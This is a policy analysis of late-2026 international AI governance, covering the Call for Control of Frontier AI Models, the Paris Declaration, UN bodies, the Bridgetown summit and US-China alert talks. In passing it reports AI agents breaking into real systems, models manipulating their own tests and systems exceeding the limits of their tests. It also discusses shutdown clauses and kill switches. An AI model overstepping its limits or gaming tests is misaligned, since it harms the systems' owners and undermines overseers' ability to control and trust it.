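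### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The two texts from late 2026 focus on safety again, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories, including William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counts 21 countries, probably because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed.

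That first list included no leader from Latin America, South Asia or any low-income country. Neither frontier state signed, nor did the UK, Japan, India or France. France's absence drew attention at home, where Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put it in the headline. France hosted a declaration of its own seven weeks later.

The leaders want more oversight of frontier AI "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits". This is a modest standard, because people in the Global North already use AI much more than people in the South, and the leaders didn't ask anyone to narrow that gap. A new testing rule that delayed every model by three months in every country would meet the standard, even though poorer countries would lose three months of use.

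Even so, the clause would rule out some real policies. The US order of June 2026, which barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, widened the gap on paper, although Americans lost access as well. A staged release that always started with American and European companies would also violate the clause, unless the developer did something for the countries that had to wait. Regulators who took the clause seriously would have to ask whom each delay or restriction would hurt before they imposed it. The governments that have so far been willing to ask this do not host the leading AI companies.

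The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that "countries across all regions" have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses an agreed threshold of ability.

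Most of the signatories have little power over the companies. The European Commission is the main exception, since it enforces a law that covers frontier models sold in the EU. The United States could make testing mandatory where the models are developed, but it didn't sign. The proposed institution depends on the frontier states even more, because inspectors can't verify anything about a model in a Virginia data centre unless the American government lets them.

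The request about expertise and evaluation is different, because the signatories could carry it out without the United States or China. Germany, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, for example, could pay for a testing laboratory in Nairobi. A single institute serving all of Africa would still put evaluation within reach of "countries across all regions", as the Call asks. If a good institute cost $10 million a year, one for each of Africa's 54 countries would cost $540 million a year. A shared institute might well be the better choice anyway, because so few people can do the work. But none of the signatories offered to fund one.

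### What the Paris Declaration adds

Unlike the Call, the Paris Declaration is signed by companies that build frontier models. The Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

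The wording also varies slightly between versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the subjects that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. The difference hardly matters in itself, because the word appears in a non-binding passage about the day's discussions, but it suggests that officials were still editing the text that day. Sierra Leone was not on the first list, so it probably had little part in the drafting and accepted a text that was nearly or entirely complete.

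Five governments signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. They accepted much less in the Declaration in November than they had asked for in the Call in September.

| Subject | What leaders asked for in the Call | What signatories agreed in Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing by outsiders | Mandatory before release | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
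| Evaluators' access to models | Enough to assess the risks | In line with "existing practices and arrangements" |
| Countries without their own testers | Access to capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | A public repository, and test methods that more regions can use |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Recognition that better reporting would be valuable |
| A new institution | Explore one that can set standards and enable verification | Explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" |

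The likely reason is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had to agree to the Paris text. A company that promises to support evaluation in line with existing practice can keep that promise by doing what it already does. But these companies run the models, so even a weak promise from them may be worth more than a strong request from a government.

Some of the promises are firm. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways to shut a model down, including during training and while only their own staff are using it. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. Sierra Leone's government made this commitment too, although there can be very few employees of AI developers for it to hear from.

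For countries that don't build frontier models, the shutdown clause is probably the most valuable part of the declaration. If a signatory's model went out of control, people in Freetown would benefit from the shutdown as much as people in San Francisco, without having to test, buy or sign anything. But the clause covers only operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't cover downloaded copies of open-weight models. It also doesn't cover Google, Meta or any Chinese developer, because none of them signed.

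A shutdown can also do harm. Suppose a clinic in Sierra Leone uses Claude to check prescriptions, and Anthropic stops the model one afternoon because it has begun attacking other systems. Stopping it is right, but the clinic still needs to check prescriptions that evening. The signatories made no promise to warn customers, keep an older model available or help essential services switch to another supplier. Anthropic kept its older models running during the June suspension, so a promise to keep an older model available would be practical.

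### The public repository

The clearest benefit for countries without testers is a repository that anyone can use. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The repository "could" contain test procedures, risk assessments, benchmarking tools and the results of stress tests, in which evaluators push a model until it fails.

Suppose Sierra Leone's health ministry is choosing between two models to answer nurses' questions. Testing both on a few hundred tasks could easily cost $20,000 in model use alone. If the repository already had comparable results for both, the ministry could skip the general tests and spend its money on questions only it is likely to ask, such as whether the models understand a nurse who mixes Krio with English. The standard format matters because two developers that report safety in their own ways can both appear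 to have the safer model.

However, the term "non-sensitive" could exclude a lot. A developer might reasonably withhold the exact wording that gets past its safeguards, but it could also withhold the finding that such wording exists, which is what a buyer most needs to know. The declaration does not specify who decides what is sensitive. A sensible rule would require developers to publish how often a safeguard failed and let them withhold only the details that someone could use in an attack.

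The repository also has no host, deadline or budget. Cost can't be the obstacle, because ten staff at $150,000 each would come to $1.5 million a year, or about $167,000 for each of the nine governments. The companies could easily pay the whole amount.

### Money, compute and access to models

The Paris Declaration contains no commitment on any of these three. The word "resources" appears once, where developers promise adequate resources for their own internal governance. No clause concerns chips, data centres, electricity, prices or subsidies. The only access to models that developers agree to support is for qualified evaluators, and no country gains a right to buy a model or keep using one.

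That leaves the opening sentence, in which the signatories "reaffirm our shared interest and common responsibility" in building AI that is "widely available to all". They wrote "commit" for disclosure and shutdown, so a diplomat would read the opening as a statement of what they hope for. It also couldn't override American law. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order, Anthropic would have to cut off Sierra Leone again, and doing so wouldn't break anything it signed in Paris.

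One clause on safety standards could help smaller countries even if they have written no standards of their own. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". In France, this refers to a regulator backed by EU law. Sierra Leone has no such standards yet, so the clause protects people there much less than it protects people in France. But because the clause also covers standards that an authority has recognised without writing them, Sierra Leone could formally recognise the EU's or Britain's and then hold OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to what they signed. It would need a few officials to follow up, and it couldn't impose a fine without passing a law, but as a first step this would cost almost nothing.

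The declaration is weaker on early warning. Signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and other "material precursor signals of serious harm", but they did not promise to share it. Less than a month later, Britain had private notice of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found in cryptography. Sierra Leone had signed the same declaration as Britain and both companies, but there is no sign that it learned of the weaknesses before the public did.

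### How many countries take part

In April 2025, the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, reported that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were missing from global discussions about governing AI (UN Geneva (2025)). The figure comes from a UN advisory body, which in 2024 chose seven initiatives outside the UN and counted the member states that belonged to none of them. The seven included the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Of the 193 UN members, 75 had joined at least one initiative, and only the G7 countries had joined all seven.

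The method is lenient because it counts a country as present even if it signed a single statement and never attended another meeting. But it misses participation in the UN itself, where every member takes part, and in regional work such as the African Union's AI strategy.

Eighty-nine countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but only 75 had taken part in any of the original seven. So at least 14 of the 118 countries that had taken part in none must have endorsed it, and probably more. At least 104 UN members did not endorse it. Sierra Leone, which belonged to none of the original seven, has since signed the Paris Declaration.

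The published lists of signatories for the two safety texts of late 2026, the Call and the Paris Declaration, cover 24 countries between them, which leaves 169 UN members on neither. Three of the 24 are African. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration. Both texts remained open to new endorsements, so the totals may rise. But since 2023, many countries have signed texts on sharing AI's benefits and few have signed texts on controlling frontier models, even though the risks reach all of them.

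The number of signatures is also a poor measure of influence. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) argues that most developing countries have a large stake in AI but limited influence over its direction, and that global governance may fail as a result. If Sierra Leone did join the Paris Declaration after others had settled the wording, it has left the 118 without gaining the kind of influence UNCTAD meant. A better measure would record which governments proposed changes to a draft and which changes survived. Hosts could easily publish this information, but they rarely do.

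### Whether promises without penalties matter

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, the centre that mocked the New Delhi text, criticised the Paris Declaration for lacking force. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, two and a half years after governments in Seoul said they would agree on such limits. Scott added that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced, or how well they could work without the two countries that lead in AI.

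Emmanuel Macron presented the result more favourably, saying that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026)). The signatories wrote more cautiously of laying "the necessary foundations". Several safety organisations also backed the text, including SaferAI and LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. People who worry about the same risks therefore disagree about whether a weak agreement is a useful start or an excuse for not making a stronger one.

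Some evidence supports the first view. In Seoul, companies promised to publish how they would assess and limit severe risks. In 2025, California made much the same thing a legal duty, with fines of up to $1 million for large developers that fail to comply. Companies that had already made the promise found it harder to argue that a law requiring it would ruin them. A public promise can also have legal consequences even without such a law, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead their customers. But such a case would be difficult to bring over a diplomatic declaration, which is much less like an advertisement than a privacy policy is.

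The failure to agree on shared thresholds is evidence for the second view. Governments let that promise lapse and faced no consequences. Regulators, customers and journalists watch companies, but hardly anyone tracks whether governments keep the commitments their ministers signed at earlier summits.

As a remedy, UNCTAD (2025) has proposed a public disclosure mechanism for AI, which would not need a treaty. It would be modelled on the reports in which companies describe their environmental and social effects in a common format, and is meant to turn global commitments into tangible results. For the Paris Declaration, this could be a web page listing which evaluations each signatory had published, which incidents it had reported and how quickly. Sierra Leone's government could then quickly check whether OpenAI or Britain had kept its commitments. Environmental reporting has a mixed record,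 because companies learn to fill in the forms well, but it does give critics facts they can cite.

The declaration promises little to most non-frontier countries, and this is a larger problem for them than the risk that signatories break their promises. CeSIA is right that the declaration lacks force, and developers may well do less than they promised. But even if every signatory complied fully and a court could punish any breach, Sierra Leone would still get no chips, money, guaranteed service or private warning.

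### What "for all" amounts to

The phrase means something different in almost every text. In Paris in February 2025, "for all and by all" described an initiative with projects and a small budget. In New Delhi it was a shared principle that nearly half the world's governments could endorse because it required nothing of them. The Call uses a negative version, that safety rules must not make existing inequality worse. In the Paris Declaration, "available to all" describes the AI that the signatories would like to build.

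The declarations do not give any country more income from AI. They also fall well short of guaranteeing a minimum level of access, because a developer or the American government can still cut a country off at any time. The phrase "for all" comes closest to being true for protection, since anyone can read a public repository, and shutting down a dangerous model protects people everywhere, whether or not their government signed. Confidential warnings, however, still go to allies first. Any government may add its name to the Call or to the Paris Declaration, but signing a finished text gives it no say in the rules.

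Governments outside the frontier states can still make some use of these promises. Kenya and South Africa could ask richer fellow signatories of the Call to pay for the evaluation it mentions, starting with one African institute. Sierra Leone could ask the other Paris signatories to set a deadline for opening the repository, and offer to supply its first tests in Krio.

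## How the United Nations gives every state a voice, and how much that voice can change

Global Issues reports that by 20 November 2026, 32 states had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, up from 20 in September, and 17 had endorsed the Paris Declaration. At least 144 of the UN's 193 members had done neither, but each of them has a vote in the General Assembly, whether or not it has money, powerful allies or an AI industry. Since 2024 the Assembly has passed resolutions on AI, appointed a scientific panel and set up a regular meeting of governments.

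| Body or text | Who takes part | What it produces | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | All 193 members, with one vote each | Recommendations | Make any government pay, share or stop |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | All members | Shared aims and a promise to create two new bodies | Create legal duties |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Yearly reports and shorter briefs | Set rules or demand data from developers |
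| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | Discussion and a summary by the co-chairs | Adopt rules |
| Security Council | 15 members, five of them with a veto | Debates and, if nine members agree, binding decisions | Act if the United States or China vetoes |

### Two resolutions and a compact

The United States drafted the Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which members adopted on 21 March 2024. It asks governments to promote safe and trustworthy systems, to avoid AI that can't comply with human rights law, and to help developing countries share the benefits. China's resolution, adopted on 1 July, deals mainly with capacity building and calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Neither resolution covers military AI. Each country supported the other's text, more than 120 states co-sponsored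 each one, and both passed without a vote.

Two years later, the US government barred all foreigners from using two Anthropic models. That order is hard to reconcile with the non-discriminatory business environment the Assembly had recommended, but the resolution was not binding, so foreign customers could not enforce it in court.

Small states had some influence over the wording. The sponsors of a resolution prefer to pass it without a vote, because this suggests that the whole world agrees, so a delegation that threatens to ask for a vote can sometimes get a sentence changed. Sierra Leone had this opportunity in New York in 2024, and probably much less of one in Paris in November 2026.

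In September 2024, members adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future. The compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI, and it committed members to creating the scientific panel (Onmanorama, 2026) and the Global Dialogue. Members took another eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work, in resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

### The scientific panel

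According to the United Nations, the Panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality. Citizens of the United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the world's AI compute, can therefore fill at most 10% of the seats. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

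UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory" in *AI explained*. The Panel's members review evidence and write reports that governments can use. They can't inspect a model or make a company hand over test results, so they know only what developers choose to disclose about unreleased systems.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, warns that AI is spreading quickly but unevenly and that this may worsen global inequality, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026). The report also says that countries will not share the benefits equitably unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and international cooperation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific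 Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

Economists had already reached much the same conclusion from the IMF's and Microsoft's figures. The Panel's report is useful mainly because more governments can accept it as neutral. According to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, the Panel's co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI. If Kenya argues in a negotiation that poor connections hold back its use of AI, it can now cite a body that the General Assembly appointed. Previously, it might have had to cite an American company that sells AI.

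The Panel also wants to correct a bias in the evidence. Governments often have to rely on research and opinions that don't reflect local conditions. A ministry in Freetown can learn little about how AI will affect market traders from a study of American office workers. On 22 November the Panel followed its report with a brief on capacity building, in which it encourages countries to test AI in their own languages, according to allAfrica (2026). Models still perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

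### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue, co-chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, two countries that do not build frontier models (United Nations (2026)). They had a mandate to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" (quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*), but not to negotiate rules.

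CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the Geneva meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because only about 104 UN members had not joined the New Delhi declaration five months earlier. He may have been counting as the UN advisory body did when it found 118 countries outside seven leading initiatives. If so, nearly all the countries those initiatives had left out came to Geneva.

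The co-chairs saw agreement emerging in four areas. One was that countries need "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Another was that gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. But the co-chairs, both ambassadors, wrote this summary themselves to describe the general mood. No government had to accept it, so Kenya, for example, can't hold the United States to it.

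In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose several steps before governments meet again in New York in May 2027. Both led the safety discussions in Geneva. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They point out that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them have no structured way to talk to each other, and ask for a formal channel between the Panel and the Dialogue. They also want a trust fund, similar to the one for the UN's climate science panel, to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups attend.

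The trust fund would be cheap. If a trip cost $5,000, the fund could bring two people from each of 100 countries to a meeting for $1 million. It would help more if it also paid for an official in each capital to follow AI between meetings, because delegates who are new to subjects such as model evaluation are unlikely to change a draft.

The proposal to build a common safety baseline from existing texts needs more care. These include the OECD's AI principles, the G7's code of conduct and the promises that companies made in Seoul. Using existing texts would save time, but most of the countries that came to Geneva had no part in writing these three. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which is also on the list, is a better starting point in this respect because all of UNESCO's members adopted it in 2021. However, it predates today's frontier models and says much less about testing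 them. Governments could still use the other texts if every member were free to amend them first.

### What developing countries asked for

Days before the Dialogue, two civil society networks published a much more radical set of demands. In the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they argue that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". American and Chinese companies dominate AI, they say, while people in the South supply minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour and have little power over the results. They asked governments to:

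- end "AI extractivism", their term for this pattern;
- apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities;
- hold companies to account for what happens in their data and AI supply chains;
- design rules for data that give countries a fair share;
- invest in public computing power for the world.

Under the 1992 climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, every country shares responsibility for climate change, but those that contributed more to it and have more resources to act have to do more. If governments spent $20 million a year on testing models in neglected languages and divided the cost by share of AI compute, the United States would pay about $15 million, China $3 million, and Sierra Leone almost nothing.

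The principle suits AI fairly well, because the countries with the most compute also have the most money and the most control over the risks. Its record on climate is less encouraging. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020 but, by the OECD's count, didn't reach that sum until 2022. The demand to end extractivism is harder to turn into an agreement, because it covers mining contracts, wages, water rights and data, which fall under different laws and ministries.

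Governments of developing countries asked for less than the two networks did, but agreed with them on some points. At the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner of the Democratic Republic of Congo rejected the role of "mere users" and warned against repeating the economic imbalances of previous decades, according to Dunya News. Her country mines most of the world's cobalt, used in batteries, and much of its tantalum, used in electronic components, but companies elsewhere earn most of the money from the finished products.

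Her objection combines two complaints that need different remedies. A place in the negotiations would address the complaint that her country receives standards written by others, but it would not make her country a producer of AI.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the same meeting and urged governments to cooperate. Their speeches were not binding, but the Council could have adopted a rule that was. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, it required every state to make financing terrorism a crime. It could similarly require every state to report serious AI incidents. The Democratic Republic of Congo has one of the ten temporary seats in 2026 and could vote for such a rule, though either frontier state could veto it. Most developing countries would have no vote, so the UN body with the most power to compel states is a poor way to give all of them a voice.

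Small island states have made similar demands. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that Sebastian Bastian, the innovation minister of the Bahamas, wants them included in global AI projects from the start. He warned that access will mean little to countries that can't use and sustain the technology. In November his prime minister, Philip Davis, warned Commonwealth countries against competing for technology investment with tax breaks and access to their citizens' data (The Tribune's *PM urges unity to confront top technology companies* (2026)). If the Bahamas offered a data-centre company ten years without tax, Barbados might offer fifteen, and the company would get a better deal than either country wanted to give. Developing countries could prevent this without any frontier state's consent, but only if they kept to an agreement among themselves.

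### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers had expected about 150. Before the meeting, the UN said that it expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages. Smith, whose company would gain sales if more people in the Global South used AI, said that the technology was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread faster there.

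Military uses of AI were not on the agenda, and the organisers did not plan a negotiated outcome. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It is an appeal to governments, companies, banks and foundations to put more money into AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also asked for three other things:

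- support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control;
- stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, especially in the Global South;
- a basic level of computing power for every country, through shared regional pools of chips.

Xinhua reports no sum, deadline or named contributor. The appeal reaches nearly everyone who could pay, but each can wait for the others to do so. Still, investment in poorer countries was a central part of the safety plan in Bridgetown, whereas at Bletchley governments offered those countries only support in principle. Finland's transport and communications ministry understood the main message similarly, as a call for human-centred, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

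At the close, Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country implement it. Amandeep Singh Gill, his technology envoy, had said of the framework that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, and Guterres accepts that no single approach will suit them all.

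Common definitions would be a modest gain. Suppose Brazil counts every unauthorised login by an AI agent as a serious incident, while Japan counts only those that cause damage. Brazil might report forty incidents and Japan five, even if agents behaved identically in both countries. With a shared definition, a small country could learn from both sets of reports without working out what each government meant.

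Governments could adopt most of the framework at home, but oversight of advanced models requires the cooperation of the developers and, in practice, of the governments where they are based. That oversight is the part of the framework that would do most to reduce the risk of losing control of a model.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to get the framework finished. The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, will come about halfway through the year he asked for. He has also proposed a Global Fund for AI capacity building.

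### Mottley's argument about safety and inclusion

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued in Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable. 谭 reports that she said a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people, so every country needs the ability to act. She also wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

Her argument is convincing for harms that testers abroad would probably miss, such as a hospital's AI assistant misunderstanding patients who speak Bajan, the creole of Barbados. It also gives rich countries a selfish reason to help. Criminals often route attacks through badly protected computers in other countries, so a trained response team in Bridgetown might stop an attack on a bank in Toronto.

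The argument is weaker for a model that goes out of control in an American data centre, which even excellent regulators in Barbados couldn't stop. Inclusion can also conflict with safety if it means giving everyone immediate access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mottley is right if inclusion means being able to test AI, respond to incidents and help write the rules, though she would be wrong if it meant giving every country every model on the same day.

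Mottley also agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reports. She wants her government to have a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in an emergency, and said the switch "has to be a condition of the sale".

Such a condition in a sales contract could simply require the developer to stop serving a ministry within an hour of an official request and to leave the ministry's records intact. In June the American government showed that it could cut off foreign customers, and this clause would give a customer's government a similar power. It would help if a tool that Barbados had bought began to misbehave, but it wouldn't stop an agent that a customer in another country was using to attack a Barbadian bank. A sales contract also wouldn't help the bank recover its losses unless the bank was itself a customer.

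Mottley said at the summit that small states often have no chance to "share perspective in the rules that affect them". Even if a small state writes its own rules, companies may lose little by ignoring them. Macron suggested in his message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Declaration before they could enter a market. The EU could probably enforce that, but Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer might prefer to lose the sale. Barbados would need its neighbours to insist on the same terms.

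### Speed, enforcement and American opposition

The UN process is slow. The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, 21 months after the Compact's adoption. The public regained access to Claude Fable 5 the same day, so the whole dispute over the American order began and ended before the Panel had published anything. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), a reporter suggested in September that the coming gathering of world leaders would be a good time for an AI summit, and Guterres replied that there was no time to prepare one.

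Defenders of the UN process can cite climate change, where governments set up a science panel in 1988, received its report in 1990 and signed a convention in 1992. That was quick for diplomacy, but four years is a very long time in AI. The short briefs from the UN's AI panel will help a little. The UN is badly suited to emergencies such as a dangerous new model or a sudden loss of access. Its pace is less of a problem for training testers, agreeing on definitions and covering more languages, because that work takes years anyway.

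Lack of enforcement is a serious weakness, but governments can turn voluntary texts into law. The UN's 1996 model law on electronic commerce is not binding, yet more than 80 countries have passed legislation based on or influenced by it. Kenya could likewise copy the new framework's testing rules into its own law and apply them to any AI that a Kenyan hospital buys. This would greatly reduce the drafting for a small ministry, but it would not let Kenyan inspectors into a laboratory in California. Guterres said that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to companies. He still thinks the UN should lead, because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented.

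American opposition weakens the UN's efforts most. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In September Donald Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". Even if all 192 other members support it, a framework without American cooperation can't provide independent oversight of most frontier models.

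American policy can change, however, since the United States drafted the Assembly's first AI resolution only two years before it voted against the Panel. Much of the UN's work doesn't need American consent. More than 20 countries, including China, have offered centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity building, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). China is also promoting its own cooperation organisation, which gives developing countries another source of help but may make the United States more suspicious of anything the UN does. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when other forms of international cooperation are shrinking.

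Guterres doesn't expect universal meetings to be enough. He has urged the countries with the most advanced AI to contact each other, exchange information and agree on some common guard rails. He also wants a later summit with "everybody on board".

If members negotiate the framework in the General Assembly, every state will be able to propose changes to a text on AI safety before it is final, a chance that none of the summit declarations clearly gave them. The sponsors will then have to decide how much to give up for American support. A text that the United States can accept will probably require little of developers. A stronger one could pass by a large majority over American objections. It would give Kenya and Barbados a standard to apply to the AI their hospitals and banks buy, but no access to the data centres where the models run.

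## Whether a few states should agree first or all states together

António Guterres wants the frontier states to agree on some guard rails first and a later summit to include everyone, but that order is open to dispute. A small agreement, between the United States and China or among a handful of states, could bind the countries where the most dangerous models are, while a universal agreement would give every country exposed to those models a say in how much danger is acceptable.

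### The case for a small agreement

Very few states can build frontier models, so a treaty signed by all the others would restrict almost nobody. If the United States and China both stopped their developers from training a model that could copy itself from computer to computer, that danger would be gone for now, whether or not Brazil had signed.

Fewer parties should also reach agreement faster. Suppose each government has a 98% chance of accepting a text and any one of them can block it. The chance that all accept is about 96% with two governments and about 2% with all 193 UN members. Real negotiations fail less often than this, because governments bargain and follow their allies, but negotiators usually win over the last few states by making the text vaguer.

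Compliance also looks easier to check, because the two frontier states hold about 90% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors with access to both could watch most of the places where anyone could train a frontier model. People in other countries would benefit even if their governments didn't sign. For example, if the pact prevented an engineered pandemic, Kenyans would be as safe from it as Americans.

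*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact limited to preventing catastrophe, so the two governments wouldn't need to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models manipulating their own tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of compute. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or pause.

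Wagman, who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. An agreement only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. If a secret head start is worth $100 billion and inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering it, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion. With a 90% chance, about $111 billion is enough. Better inspection can therefore substitute for harsher penalties, and neither government has to trust the other.

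This reasoning fails if a government believes that whoever gets ahead wins everything, because then no penalty is large enough to deter it from cheating. Donald Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). If he means it literally, a pact would need inspections that could catch cheating before the cheater got ahead.

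### What the United States and China have agreed

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but didn't formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

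At their Washington summit a few days later, the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry still called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

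By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss slowing development, but that was not among Bessent's topics.

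On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to chips, including rented ones. Three days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a similar statement that Joe Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons two years earlier. The Chinese account mentions cooperation but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The chip dispute remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

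An alert channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack and strike back. A call from Washington within the hour could stop them. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires shared vulnerability rather than trust. The German Marshall Fund lists Google's Gemini, OpenAI's agents and the Chinese model Kimi K3 among the systems that went beyond the limits of their tests, so both countries are vulnerable.

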